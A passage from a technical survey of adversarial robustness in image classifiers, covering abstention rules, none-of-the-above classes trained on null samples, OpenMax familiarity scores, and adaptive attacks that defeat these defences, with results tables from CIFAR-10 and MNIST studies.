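High dimension helps because a random line is less likely to pass near any given point as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose τ is half of r. In a plane, a third of all lines through F(x) pass within τ of a wrong-class example at distance r. The share falls to 13% in three dimensions and about 0.06% in ten. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the bound on the probability is 98 with ten features, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With 512 features, the bound is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁹.

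A large enough training set could defeat the rule. If the regions within τ of wrong-class examples covered a sphere around the input, every line would hit one of those regions. Covering the sphere would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with n₂ − n₃. Balcan and colleagues point out that a designer with that many examples could use a random sample of them.

The benefit of abstaining depends on where the classifier abstains. A linear classifier that abstains close to its boundaries gains nothing here, because the attacker can move an input past the uncertain strip to a region where the classifier is very confident. The nearest-neighbour rule works because it accepts only inputs near its training examples, which limits what Scheirer and colleagues called open space risk.

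### How often it refuses genuine inputs

A classifier that always answered "don't know" would never give the attacker a wrong label, so a guarantee also has to limit refusals of ordinary inputs. Balcan and colleagues prove such a limit for data that forms clusters. Suppose N balls of radius τ/2 cover all but a fraction δ of the genuine inputs, and each ball contains at least a fraction β of them. If the training set has at least

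(1/β) × ln(N/γ)

examples, then with probability 1 − γ the classifier refuses at most a fraction δ of genuine inputs. With that many examples, every ball probably contains at least one, and any other input in the same ball lies within τ of it. For 100 balls that each hold 1% of the data, 921 examples are enough for 99% certainty.

The defence needs many more training examples when the data spreads out in many directions. Balcan and colleagues measure this spread by a doubling dimension d, meaning that doubling a ball's radius multiplies the share of data inside it by at most 2 to the power d. If the data is five times as wide as the threshold τ and d is 3, then by their formula about 13,600 examples are enough to guarantee with 99% certainty that every genuine input has a training example within τ. If d is 10, the number is about 350 billion. The defence therefore works best when the feature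 space has many dimensions but the genuine data varies in only a few of them.

To choose τ, they minimise

(share of attacked inputs that get a wrong label) + c × (share of genuine inputs refused)

where c is now the cost of a refusal. Setting c to 1/2 means that preventing one wrong answer is worth two refusals. They also show how to adjust τ as batches of test data arrive from related tasks. Under some smoothness conditions, the total extra cost compared with the best fixed threshold grows only with about the square root of the number of batches, so the average extra cost per batch shrinks towards zero.

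### The test on CIFAR-10

Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 512 features. They trained it by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart. In the supervised version, images are related if they share a label. In the self-supervised version, related images are altered copies of the same picture, such as crops or recolourings, and training uses no labels.

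An additional cleaning step deleted every training example within distance σ of an example from another class. For each test image, the attacker was given one random line in the feature space, and an exact algorithm found a point on that line where the attack succeeded, if one existed.

| Features | Final classifier | Wrong, no attack | Wrong, under attack | Refused, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
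| Supervised | Linear, must answer | 5.6% | 100% | – |
| Supervised | Nearest neighbour, τ = 3, no cleaning | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | Nearest neighbour, τ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Supervised | Nearest neighbour, τ = 2, σ = 2 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Self-supervised | Linear, must answer | 8.9% | 100% | – |
| Self-supervised | Nearest neighbour, τ = 3, no cleaning | 15.4% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
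| Self-supervised | Nearest neighbour, τ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 33.4% |
| Self-supervised | Nearest neighbour, τ = 2, σ = 2 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 49.9% |

The threshold alone protected only some images. With supervised features and no cleaning, the attacker still beat the rule with τ = 3 on 60.5% of images. The theorem doesn't cover images that already have a wrong-class training example within τ, and the cleaning step removes many of these examples.

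With both steps, the protection can come with only a small loss of performance on unattacked images. The supervised network with τ = 2 misclassified or refused 7.4% of them, compared with 5.6% for the linear classifier. But the version with the lowest error under attack, 1.2%, refused a third of the unattacked images.

This experiment tests the theorem's model of an attack, not the security of an image classifier. The attack changed the features directly, so no one had to find an altered image that would produce those features.

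In a further test with supervised features and τ = 1, giving the attacker more dimensions lowered the share of images on which the attack failed to produce a wrong label, from 94.5% with one dimension to 74.7% with 200. These figures may overstate the classifier's robustness because they come from a faster, approximate attack. Balcan and colleagues say that this attack works well when τ is small, but without a threshold it can be far too weak. On the self-supervised network with no threshold, it left 81.5% of images with correct labels, while the exact attack left almost none.

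### The weakness doesn't come from unseen classes

In both theorems, every input belongs to a class on the list and keeps its correct label throughout, so the class list can be complete. The attacker breaks the assumption that test inputs come from the training distribution, but does so equally for both classifiers. The classifiers differ only in that one must choose a label and the other may abstain. Forced choice can therefore be a serious weakness even in a closed world, because a list that covers every genuine input doesn't cover every point an attacker can reach.

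The result depends on what counts as success. Abstention makes it easy for an attacker to cause false novelty, the refusal of a genuine input. The rule accepts only points within τ of a finite set of training examples, so moving an input far enough in any direction takes it outside that region. The attacker can therefore change any picture of a cat so that the classifier returns "don't know", an output that a forced-choice classifier doesn't have.

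The assumption that the direction is random is even more important. An attacker who can choose the direction and move any distance can place the features exactly on a training example from another class. The nearest-neighbour rule then gives the wrong label at a distance of zero, so no abstention threshold helps. Balcan and colleagues state that no defence works against this attacker.

The theorem allows some bias in the direction. If some subspaces are likelier than others, but no subspace's probability density exceeds a limit κ, the bound grows roughly in proportion to κ. Since the bound can be as small as 1 in 10 to the power 149, there is room for a lot of bias. But an attacker who aims at a particular class goes beyond this kind of bias, because the class-difference directions of a linear classifier are far from random, and Jetley and colleagues found that the most effective directions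 in deep networks are linked to particular classes. The theorem is therefore most convincing where the attacker can't choose the direction, as when a company doesn't know how a rating formula uses its numbers.

### The price of abstaining

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, for a classifier with two classes and a fixed boundary, enlarging the region where it abstains always lowers the adversarial error but raises the nominal error, however the region is chosen. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that the classifier mislabels without abstaining, and the nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that it mislabels or abstains on.

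In one of their examples, each input is a single positive number and the two classes are equally common. Values in each class follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 2/3 for one class and 2 for the other. The attack shifts these means to about 0.83 and 1.43. A classifier that always answers, using the best boundary of about 1.1, has a nominal error of 31% and an adversarial error of 40%. If it instead abstains on everything between 0.8 and 1.5, the nominal error rises to 41% and the adversarial error falls to 30%.

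Here the classifier loses about as much as it gains, but the theorem doesn't require this. It establishes only the direction of each change, which follows almost directly from the definitions. Enlarging the abstention region can only add refusals of genuine inputs and remove successful attacks. Nominal error rises only if some genuine inputs fall in the added region. The nearest-neighbour rule gets much of its protection by abstaining where no genuine inputs fall, which doesn't raise that error.

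How much adversarial error falls for a given rise in nominal error depends on where the designer puts the abstention region. For one-dimensional inputs, Al Makdah and colleagues show that at the best solution, moving any edge of the region slightly must give the same reduction in adversarial error per unit of nominal error. Otherwise, the designer could improve the result by extending the edge that gives the larger reduction and pulling back another. Al Makdah and colleagues also tested four MNIST classifiers that abstained when their top probability was below a cutoff. As the cutoff rose from 0.5 to 1, the nominal error climbed to 100% and the adversarial error fell to zero.

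### Abstaining near the boundary

When the attacker has a small perturbation budget, the best place to abstain is different. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, start with an adversarially trained classifier and make it abstain on every input within a distance γ of a decision boundary. They prove a bound using each input's signed margin, which is its distance to the nearest boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier gets the input wrong. Let M(t) be the share of genuine inputs whose signed margin is below t. Then

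natural error = M(γ)

adversarial error ≤ M(ε − γ)

where natural error counts both mistakes and refusals, and ε is the attacker's budget.

A change of size ε can lower an input's signed margin by at most ε. The classifier gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining only if the altered input lies more than γ beyond the boundary, where its signed margin is below −γ. The original input's margin must therefore have been below ε − γ. Any increase in γ reduces the margin an attacker can overcome by the same amount.

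When γ equals ε, the formula swaps the two errors. The new natural error is M(ε), which is what the adversarial error could have been without abstention, and the new adversarial error is at most M(0), the original natural error. The results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, fit this well.

| Abstains within | Correct, no attack | Refused, no attack | Wrong, no attack | Wrong, under attack |
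|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

In the last row, the natural error is 50.3%, close to the 50.9% of attacks that succeeded without abstention. The adversarial error is 11.7%, well within the limit of 22.9%. This makes the classifier safer, but it now gives an answer for only about half of ordinary images. Laidlaw and Feizi's alternative, which trains an extra "abstain" output, gave a slightly better trade-off.

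The rule also abstained on inputs it wasn't designed for. With a distance of 4/255, it abstained on 94% of pure-noise images, and with 8/255, on all of them. These images evidently lie close to this network's decision boundaries, which fits the low confidence that Sehwag and colleagues measured on noise.

In practice, nobody can compute the exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi's system instead attacks each input and abstains if the attack changes the label. The attack slows every answer, and if it is too weak, the system may accept an input it should have refused.

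Their rule abstains near the boundaries, which suits it to an attacker who can make only small changes and will usually end up just past a boundary. Balcan and colleagues' rule abstains far from the training data, so it is suited to an attacker who can move the features any distance and can go far beyond the boundary. A system exposed to both kinds of attacker needs to abstain in both places.

### How much distance abstention can buy

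Abstention can help much less against an attacker with a fixed budget than it does in the theorems about unlimited movement. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a forced-choice classifier with similar robustness to changes of size ε/2.

Suppose an attacker has moved a picture of a cat by at most ε/2. The new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered picture for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original picture lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered picture, and so within ε of the original. Since the detector is robust to changes of size ε, it accepts no wrongly labeled input in that range, so the new classifier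 must return "cat".

The option to abstain can nearly double the size of the changes a classifier can withstand. Suppose two classes lie on a line, with every genuine input of one class at 0 and every genuine input of the other at 10. A classifier that must always answer does best with its boundary at 5, and it can withstand changes of up to 5. A classifier that accepts only inputs very close to 0 or 10, and abstains on the rest, can withstand changes of almost 10. No classifier can withstand a change of 10, because that turns one class's input into the other's.

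The new classifier isn't practical, because searching every input within ε/2 takes far too long. Detection could still take much less computation than classification, even if it is nearly as hard in principle. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector, so a good detector can't need much less data than a robust classifier does.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance would imply a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. Such a classifier might exist, but the tests more likely used weak attacks. The approximate attack in Balcan and colleagues' experiments shows how much a weak attack can affect test results.

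Tramèr's limit doesn't contradict the theorems of Balcan and colleagues. His construction works because the defender knows the attacker can make any change within the budget, so the classifier can search through those changes in reverse. When the attacker is confined to a random subspace, the defender doesn't know which one. If the defender did, the classifier could search that subspace for an accepted point and usually recover the right label. Otherwise it would have to search in every direction and would find accepted points from every class. Abstention gains at most a factor of two in distance against an attacker with a known budget, but it can help far more when the attacker has few options and the defender doesn't know what they are.

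### Test inputs with no restriction at all

These guarantees all assume limits on how an attacker can change a genuine input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead addresses arbitrary test inputs, which need not be altered versions of anything in the training data. Balcan and colleagues describe its result as a guarantee of performance on a test distribution that the attacker chooses, provided the learner receives unlabelled examples from that distribution in advance.

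A learner that sees all its inputs before answering has a large advantage, because it can detect that many of them resemble nothing in its training data and abstain on those. A mail server could collect its inputs first and scan a day's attachments in one batch, but a car has to respond to each camera image as it arrives.

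## Adding a none-of-the-above class

Most of the abstaining classifiers described so far refuse to answer when an input is too far from the training data or too close to a decision boundary. A designer can also train the network itself to abstain, by adding a none-of-the-above class and including examples of it, called null samples, in the training data. A CIFAR-10 network built this way has eleven outputs, one for each of the ten original labels and one for none of the above.

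The extra output fixes one defect of softmax, which is that a faint resemblance to a frog can produce the same probabilities as a strong one. In the earlier mushroom example, logits of 3 for "frog" and 0 for the rest gave the same probabilities as −5 for "frog" and −8 for the rest. With an eleventh logit that stays at 0, none-of-the-above gets 3% in the first case and 99% in the second.

Whether the eleventh logit is high for the right inputs depends on the null samples. The network still has to choose one of its outputs, and it learned the eleventh from a finite set of examples. Although "none of the above" makes the class list logically complete, since every possible input either belongs to one of the ten original classes or doesn't, the designer has replaced the assumption that no unseen classes exist with the assumption that unseen inputs will resemble the null samples.

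### What the reject region changes

In the earlier example of two classes on a line, with genuine inputs at 0 and 10, the best forced-choice boundary was at 5. If training on null samples makes the classifier reject everything between 3 and 7, an attacker who starts at 0 has to move the input 7 units instead of 5 to get the other label, but only 3 units to get it rejected.

A none-of-the-above class adds a fourth score to the earlier three-class example. Here that score is twice the input's third number, minus 3. The unseen object at (0.1, 0, 5) scores 7 on it, so the classifier rejects the object. An attacker must now change the object by about 3.13 to get it labelled class 2, up from 0.07 without the new class. But the genuine member of class 1 at (2, 1, 0) is still only 0.71 away from class 2, because no part of the reject region lies between it and class 2.

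The extra class can guard against unseen objects without protecting the known classes from each other, or do the reverse, depending on where the null samples used to train it lie. In high dimensions, these samples can also leave gaps that let an attacker avoid the reject region and reach a wrong label.

### Null samples made from noise and scrambled digits

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, tried the idea on MNIST digits. Roos's summary for the website Towards Data Science, *Using null samples to shape decision spaces and defend against adversarial attacks*, begins with a toy problem. Each image is a row of three pixels, so the space of possible images can be drawn as a cube. An object is a pair of neighbouring pixels with particular values. It can sit at either end of the row, so each of the two classes occupies two separate regions of the cube. An ordinary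 network divided the whole cube between the two classes. When Roos added a null output and trained it on uniformly random images, the network assigned much tighter regions to the two classes.

Random noise works in three dimensions because it covers the whole space. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the chance that a random three-pixel image comes within 0.1 of a given image at every pixel is at most 0.2³, or 0.8%. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the chance is at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10⁵⁴⁸. If a network's null samples are all random noise, practically none of them will be close to a digit.

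For MNIST, Roos therefore added two other kinds of null sample: images that mix different digits, and digit images cut into tiles and shuffled. All the null samples come from random numbers or the training digits, so this version needs no outside data. Roos tested the networks on digits altered by a single step along the signs of the gradient, at many strengths.

Networks trained on mixed digits were good at avoiding wrong labels when the change was small, and those trained on shuffled digits were good at it when the change was large. Networks trained on both rarely gave a wrong digit, whatever the size of the change, and still read unaltered digits accurately. However, they rejected modestly changed digits that people could identify easily, so Roos writes that the models "trade misclassifications for null classifications".

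A bigger problem with this test is that Roos computed the attacks on an ordinary network and then applied them to the null-trained ones. An attacker who knew about the null class would compute them differently.

### Null samples made from attacks

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, made their null samples by attacking their own network as they trained it. Their method, which they call NULL labelling, doesn't need outside data either.

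A slightly altered digit is still a digit, so they didn't want the network to reject every altered image outright. They first measured how many pixels an attack had to change in each of a set of spare images to fool the network. If half the attacks succeeded with fewer than a certain number of changed pixels, a training image with that many changed pixels got a target of 50% for NULL. On MNIST, the correct digit then got a target of 45%, and the other nine digits shared the last 5%.

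The attacker has a small labelled dataset and can't see inside the target network, so they train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the altered images also fool the target. This often works on an undefended network. With 150 labelled digits and changes of 10% of the maximum possible size, 66% of targeted attacks carried over to an ordinary MNIST network.

With NULL labelling, none did. On a set of German traffic signs, success was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and under 10% for attacks that changed every pixel slightly. Accuracy on unaltered images changed little, from 99.35% to 99.46% on digits and from 97.77% to 97.37% on signs. Querying the target didn't help the attacker much, because the target returned NULL for most altered images and so revealed little about its other boundaries.

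Most of the attacks that succeeded on traffic signs made moderate changes. The network usually labelled lightly altered signs correctly and rejected heavily altered ones. An attacker with access to the network could search directly for changes in that middle range, but the defence was designed for attackers without access, and these results don't cover attackers who have it.

### The Naval Postgraduate School's version

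The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, has worked on this defence for several years for practical reasons. Barton, Jatho and Berzins (2021) note in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* that the Navy wants to adopt machine learning quickly, while adversarial examples remain an unsolved flaw in it. Barton developed an early system, Padnet, which created the samples for its none-of-the-above class by blending examples through linear interpolation.

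Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, wanted the extra class to catch attacks it hadn't seen in training. This is hard because, as one of Kallis's diagrams shows, the null samples form separate pockets along the boundary between two known classes, leaving gaps. Kallis tried to fill more of the space by either combining several attacks on the same image (3-Mix) or pasting the most informative part of one image into another (SaliencyMix).

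On average, ten attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the best 3-Mix network, 31% against the best SaliencyMix network, and 77% against the best network trained with Mixup, an existing blending method used for comparison. The ten attacks work in quite different ways, but all are standard attacks, and nothing in a standard attack steers it away from a none-of-the-above class.

Mendolia (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Failures in Neural Networks*, reports that the earlier networks did worse against some of the more complex attacks. To address this, Mendolia gives the network a prior, a built-in bias towards none-of-the-above, and searches for the strength of bias that best reduces attack success on CIFAR-10. This lowered the success of some of the complex attacks. If the bias is a constant added to the extra class's logit, however, the reject region grows at the expense of every known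 class, and some genuine images fall into it.

### Null samples from other datasets

None of these versions uses pictures of unseen objects. Open-set recognition methods do treat all unseen classes as one additional class, but researchers designed most of them without an attacker in mind. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020), an attacker who altered the images cut the AUROC for spotting unseen classes from 0.81 to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

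Sehwag and colleagues combined the extra class, which they call a background class, with adversarial training. During training they attacked both the CIFAR-10 images and a set of outside images, and minimised

α × loss(attacked known image, its label) + (1 − α) × loss(attacked outside image, "background")

where α sets the balance between the two. The second term supplies what ordinary adversarial training lacks, a direct constraint on the scores around unseen objects.

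Training the none-of-the-above class on only 5,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures cut the target success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%. Using 5,000 VOC12 photographs instead cut it to 15.8%, so much of the protection carried over to pictures from a source the network hadn't trained on. Using 5,000 images from each of four sources (ImageNet, VOC12, MNIST and internet photographs) gave the best results. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1% with one source and 3.1% with all four, and robustness on known images barely changed.

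This is better evidence than the earlier experiments because the attacks were targeted. An attack targeting "frog" succeeds only if "frog" scores higher than every other output, including the background class, so a rejection can't be counted as a success. However, the 7.4% counts only images that received the label the attacker chose, and an image that missed "frog" may have been classified as "deer" instead of being rejected.

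It is harder to tell how far the protection extends. Sehwag and colleagues found that training on varied collections of photographs, such as ImageNet and VOC12, carried over best. None of their training sets consisted of noise, although noise had been the most successful starting point for attacks on the adversarially trained network. They say the main challenge is to be robust to all unfamiliar inputs, and no list of datasets can establish that.

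### A stopped attack and a protected input

On the line with genuine inputs at 0 and 10, suppose the attacker may move the input at 0 by up to 8. The wrong label begins at 7, so it's within reach. But an attack that stops as soon as the label changes will stop at 3, inside the reject region. Someone who runs this attack and counts a rejection as a failed attack will wrongly conclude that the input is safe, because the attack stopped too early. If the limit were 6, the wrong label would be out of reach and the input would be safe from it.

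Many standard attacks can fail in this way. DeepFool moves an input toward the nearest decision boundary, which may now be the edge of the reject region. An untargeted attack that lowers the probability of "cat" can do so by raising the probability of none-of-the-above, and this may well be the easiest way after training on attacked images. The attack changes the answer, but it doesn't give the attacker a wrong label from the known classes.

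In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) took seven well-known attacks on image classifiers and one on a text classifier, identified how each fails when the network has a none-of-the-above class, and adapted it. They conclude that the extra class alone doesn't solve the basic problem of defending networks against such attacks. Their conclusion is more convincing because Barton developed Padnet and supervised Kallis's work, and his co-author McClure supervised Mendolia's. They have also released the adapted attacks so that anyone who proposes a defence of this kind can test it against them.

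The adaptation is a change of objective. Against an ordinary classifier, an attacker who starts with a cat needs

highest score among the wrong labels > score of "cat"

With the extra class, the attacker needs

highest score among the wrong known labels > both the score of "cat" and the score of "none of the above"

The second condition is stricter, so the extra class may still make some inputs safer. The benefit depends on how many inputs have no point within the attacker's budget that satisfies this condition.

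A related defence suggests how much of the apparent protection can disappear. It adds a dummy class for each known class, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs. Training steers attacked cats towards "dummy cat", which the system then reports as "cat". The extra outputs recover the label instead of rejecting the input, but they catch attacks in the same way as a none-of-the-above class. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested this defence with AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, and with an attack that tries to avoid both "cat" and "dummy cat". They combined the dummy classes with three kinds of adversarial training and let the attacks change each pixel by up to 8/255.

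| Data | Adversarial training | Correct, no attack | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

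In the first row, the apparent robustness fell by half under the adapted attack. The ranking of the three networks on CIFAR-10 also reversed, so a designer who relied on AutoAttack would have picked the weakest one. The adapted attack's advantage didn't come from more computation. Against the first network, it surpassed AutoAttack's final result within three steps, while AutoAttack takes 4,900.

Some robustness did survive, since 29.52% is well above zero. But these networks also had adversarial training, which provides robustness without any dummy classes. Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had no option to abstain, labelled about 49% of attacked images correctly at the same budget. That network was less accurate on unaltered images (77.1%) and faced a different attack, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dummy classes mainly improved accuracy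 on ordinary images, and that much of the robustness they seemed to add came from the choice of attack.

Jatho and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict Balcan and colleagues' theorem, which applies to a nearest-neighbour rule attacked in a random direction. A trained reject class has no such guarantee, and the attackers here choose their direction.

### When a rejection does harm

Hosseini and colleagues count a NULL answer as a failed attack, because it signals that something suspicious is going on. They argue that rejecting an input often does little harm. A doctor can order another test, and a self-driving car can hand control to its driver.

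This is reasonable when rejections are rare and someone is available to deal with them. An attacker can change both conditions. Kallis suggests that each none-of-the-above answer could trigger an alert for investigation, which would help expose an attack on, for example, a stream of satellite images. But anyone able to alter those images could also swamp the investigators with alerts. A driver who has to take over just before a junction may not have time to work out what the sign says.

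Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that have this kind of effect on networks without a reject class. The attacks keep the predicted label the same but lower the network's confidence in it, either by making two classes look equally likely or by spreading the uncertainty across all classes. They list unnecessary interventions, delayed diagnoses and loss of trust among the possible harms, and note that ordinary adversarial training leaves networks vulnerable to these attacks. If a system sends every doubtful scan to a specialist, an attacker can lengthen the queue without causing a wrong diagnosis.

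A system's response to a rejection matters as much as how often it rejects. A door that stays shut when the camera's output is "none of the above" keeps out intruders but sometimes locks out its owner. The copyright filter that the streaming pirate wants to evade lets rejected content through, so a larger reject region makes the attack easier.

Tests of these defences should therefore report wrong labels and rejections separately, because a low count of wrong labels can hide many rejections. In Roos's tests on digits, the attack rarely made the null-trained networks give a wrong label, but they rejected many digits that a person could still read.

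### Penalising the volume a class claims

All these versions depend on the designer's choice of null samples. *Open-Category Classification*, a forum post from 2018, proposes dropping them and directly penalising a network for assigning too much of the input space to known classes. It borrows an example from *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start*, in which a learner sees five burritos. The learner should draw the smallest region around them that still leaves room for a new burrito that isn't identical to the others down to the molecule.

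The proposal adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = error on the training data + penalty for complexity + penalty for volume

The volume is the share of all possible inputs that get any label other than "unknown". The complexity penalty is meant to stop the network from drawing a tiny, contorted region around each training example. A single odd-looking cat might then stay outside the "cat" region, because including it would add too much volume. With more cats like it, the error term would grow until the region expanded to include them.

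A commenter on the post considered multiplying the error by the volume, but noticed that a network that labels every input "unknown" assigns no volume to any other class, so the product is zero however many cats it gets wrong. Adding the error and volume avoids this, but the designer still has to choose their weights. According to the post, the raw share of the input space would be far too small to affect training, so it needs rescaling first.

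The main difficulty is measuring the volume of input space assigned to a class. There are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, which is too many to check. Random sampling helps little, because practically every sample is noise. The calculation is easy for a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests. A tree that tests one pixel with 256 possible values, and outputs "cat" above 191 and "unknown" otherwise, assigns 64/256 of the space, or 25%, to "cat". There is no similarly easy calculation for deep networks. According to the post, one could estimate the typical activity of each layer in turn, but this would probably work little better than random sampling.

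Its preferred idea is to compress each image into a short list of numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild images from such lists, and to measure volume in that smaller space. In many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so probing for the outer edge would be enough. The number of probes still grows exponentially with the length of the list. With ten points per dimension, a list of 20 numbers would take something like 10¹⁹ probes. The autoencoder also has to give unfamiliar things different numbers from familiar ones. If it gives mushrooms the same numbers as frogs, shrinking the "frog" region can't separate them.

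The post reports no experiments. It suggests starting with inputs small enough to enumerate and comparing a network trained with the volume penalty to an ordinary one.

Even an exact measurement of volume might not help much against small changes. Suppose a class occupies a box in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, and training shortens every side by 1%. This shrinks the box to 0.99³⁰⁷² of its original volume, or about four parts in 100 trillion. Training can therefore remove nearly all of the volume measured in the loss function while hardly moving the class's boundaries.

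## Detecting unfamiliar inputs under attack

A designer can also leave a network's outputs unchanged and add a detector that rejects inputs with a low familiarity score. Many detectors calculate this score from the network's logits or probabilities, which attackers already know how to change.

### Three familiarity scores

The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the maximum softmax probability, the highest class probability. Another is the maximum logit, the highest class score before softmax, which keeps information about the overall level of the class scores that softmax discards.

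*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* introduced OpenMax, which uses the whole pattern of logits. A photograph of a great white shark, for example, also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for baseballs. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training images to get a class mean. It then measures the distance from each image's logits to the mean and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the experiments). The fitted distribution converts a new input's distance from a class mean into the probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

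OpenMax does this for the highest-scoring classes. It multiplies each of their logits vₖ by a weight wₖ, which falls as the outlier probability rises, and gives what it removes to an extra output:

v_unknown = sum of vₖ(1 − wₖ)

Softmax then runs over all K + 1 outputs. Suppose a three-class network gives "frog" a logit of 6, "deer" 2 and "cat" 1, and OpenMax revises only the "frog" logit, multiplying it by a weight of 0.1. The "frog" logit falls to 0.6, and the other 5.4 goes to "unknown", which ends up with 95% of the probability. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low. Unlike a trained none-of-the-above class, OpenMax needs no null samples.

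"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits open space risk when distance is measured between logits. The proof doesn't cover how far a small change to the pixels can move those logits. The paper argues that attacks should become much harder, because an attacker must also get the relative scores of the other 999 ImageNet classes right. It acknowledges that an attack meant to get a hammerhead classified as a great white shark would probably still succeed, and it reports no tests on sets of adversarial images.

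### Why one attack can change both answers

An attacker with a mushroom may want the classifier to give it a chosen label T and a high familiarity score. These goals are almost the same when the score is the maximum softmax probability or ODIN, because once T is the top label, its probability is the familiarity score. The attacker only has to keep raising that probability after the label changes.

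With the maximum logit, the two goals differ slightly. In a linear classifier, T's lead over the current label y grows fastest along the class-difference direction, w_T − w_y, while T's own score grows fastest along w_T. But moving a distance t along w_T/‖w_T‖ changes both:

- T's score rises by t‖w_T‖
- T's lead over y rises by t(‖w_T‖² − w_T · w_y) / ‖w_T‖

The second quantity is positive unless y's weights have an equal or larger component in T's direction, so one movement usually serves both goals.

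If the detector in the earlier three-class example requires a top score of at least 0.5, it rejects the unseen object at (0.1, 0, 5), whose top score is 0.1. An attacker can get the object accepted as class 1 by raising its first number by 0.4, or as class 2 by raising its second number by 0.5. Making the genuine member of class 1 at (2, 1, 0) look unfamiliar takes a larger change, about 1.58, because the attacker has to bring two scores down to 0.5. The three scores in this classifier always add up to zero, so an attacker cannot push the top score below zero, but there is no limit on raising it.

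### Aiming at the centre of a class

If a crude attack only drives up the logit for "goldfish", the other logits may drift away from the usual goldfish pattern, and OpenMax then moves the score to "unknown". *Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017) tested an attack that takes this pattern into account. Boult also co-authored OpenMax.

Their attack picks a target list of logits t and repeatedly alters the image to reduce

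½ × ‖t − logits of the image‖²

They tried two kinds of target. The first set the chosen class to 100 and every other class to −100. The second was the chosen class's mean, from which OpenMax measures distance. They ran both on GoogLeNet, with ordinary softmax and with OpenMax, starting from eight photographs, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. From each starting image, they tried to reach every other ImageNet class. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the images in each group.

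| Starting images | Softmax, 100/−100 target | Softmax, class mean | OpenMax, 100/−100 target | OpenMax, class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.3–100% | 96.9–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| Patterned images | 99.6–99.9% | 95.0–97.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |
| Noise | 99.0–99.9% | 95.0–96.1% | 75.3–79.3% | 95.1–95.6% |

OpenMax gave some protection against attacks that used the crude target and practically none against those that used the class mean. Attacks could make the model classify a picture of a marmot as any of 64.5% of the other classes with the crude target, and any of 99.5% with the class mean. The changes to the picture were barely visible, and the quality of the class-mean attacks did not differ significantly between softmax and OpenMax (p = 0.741).

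The test was small, with only twelve images and one network, though each image had about 1,000 target classes. The attack also stopped as soon as the target class ranked first, sometimes with a low probability. For example, the network classified one altered image of a stingray as a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9%. Rozsa and colleagues accepted the top-ranked class and left out OpenMax's second rule, which rejects inputs when the highest probability is low. That rule might have caught some of these images, unless the attacker kept altering them to raise the target's probability.

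If a detector measures familiarity as closeness to a class, an attacker can work against both the classifier and the detector by pursuing a single goal. Moving an image towards the centre of the "goldfish" class raises both the classifier's goldfish score and the detector's familiarity score.

### Whether the attacker knows what the image shows

For these detectors, AUROC (often shortened to AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 50 is chance level.

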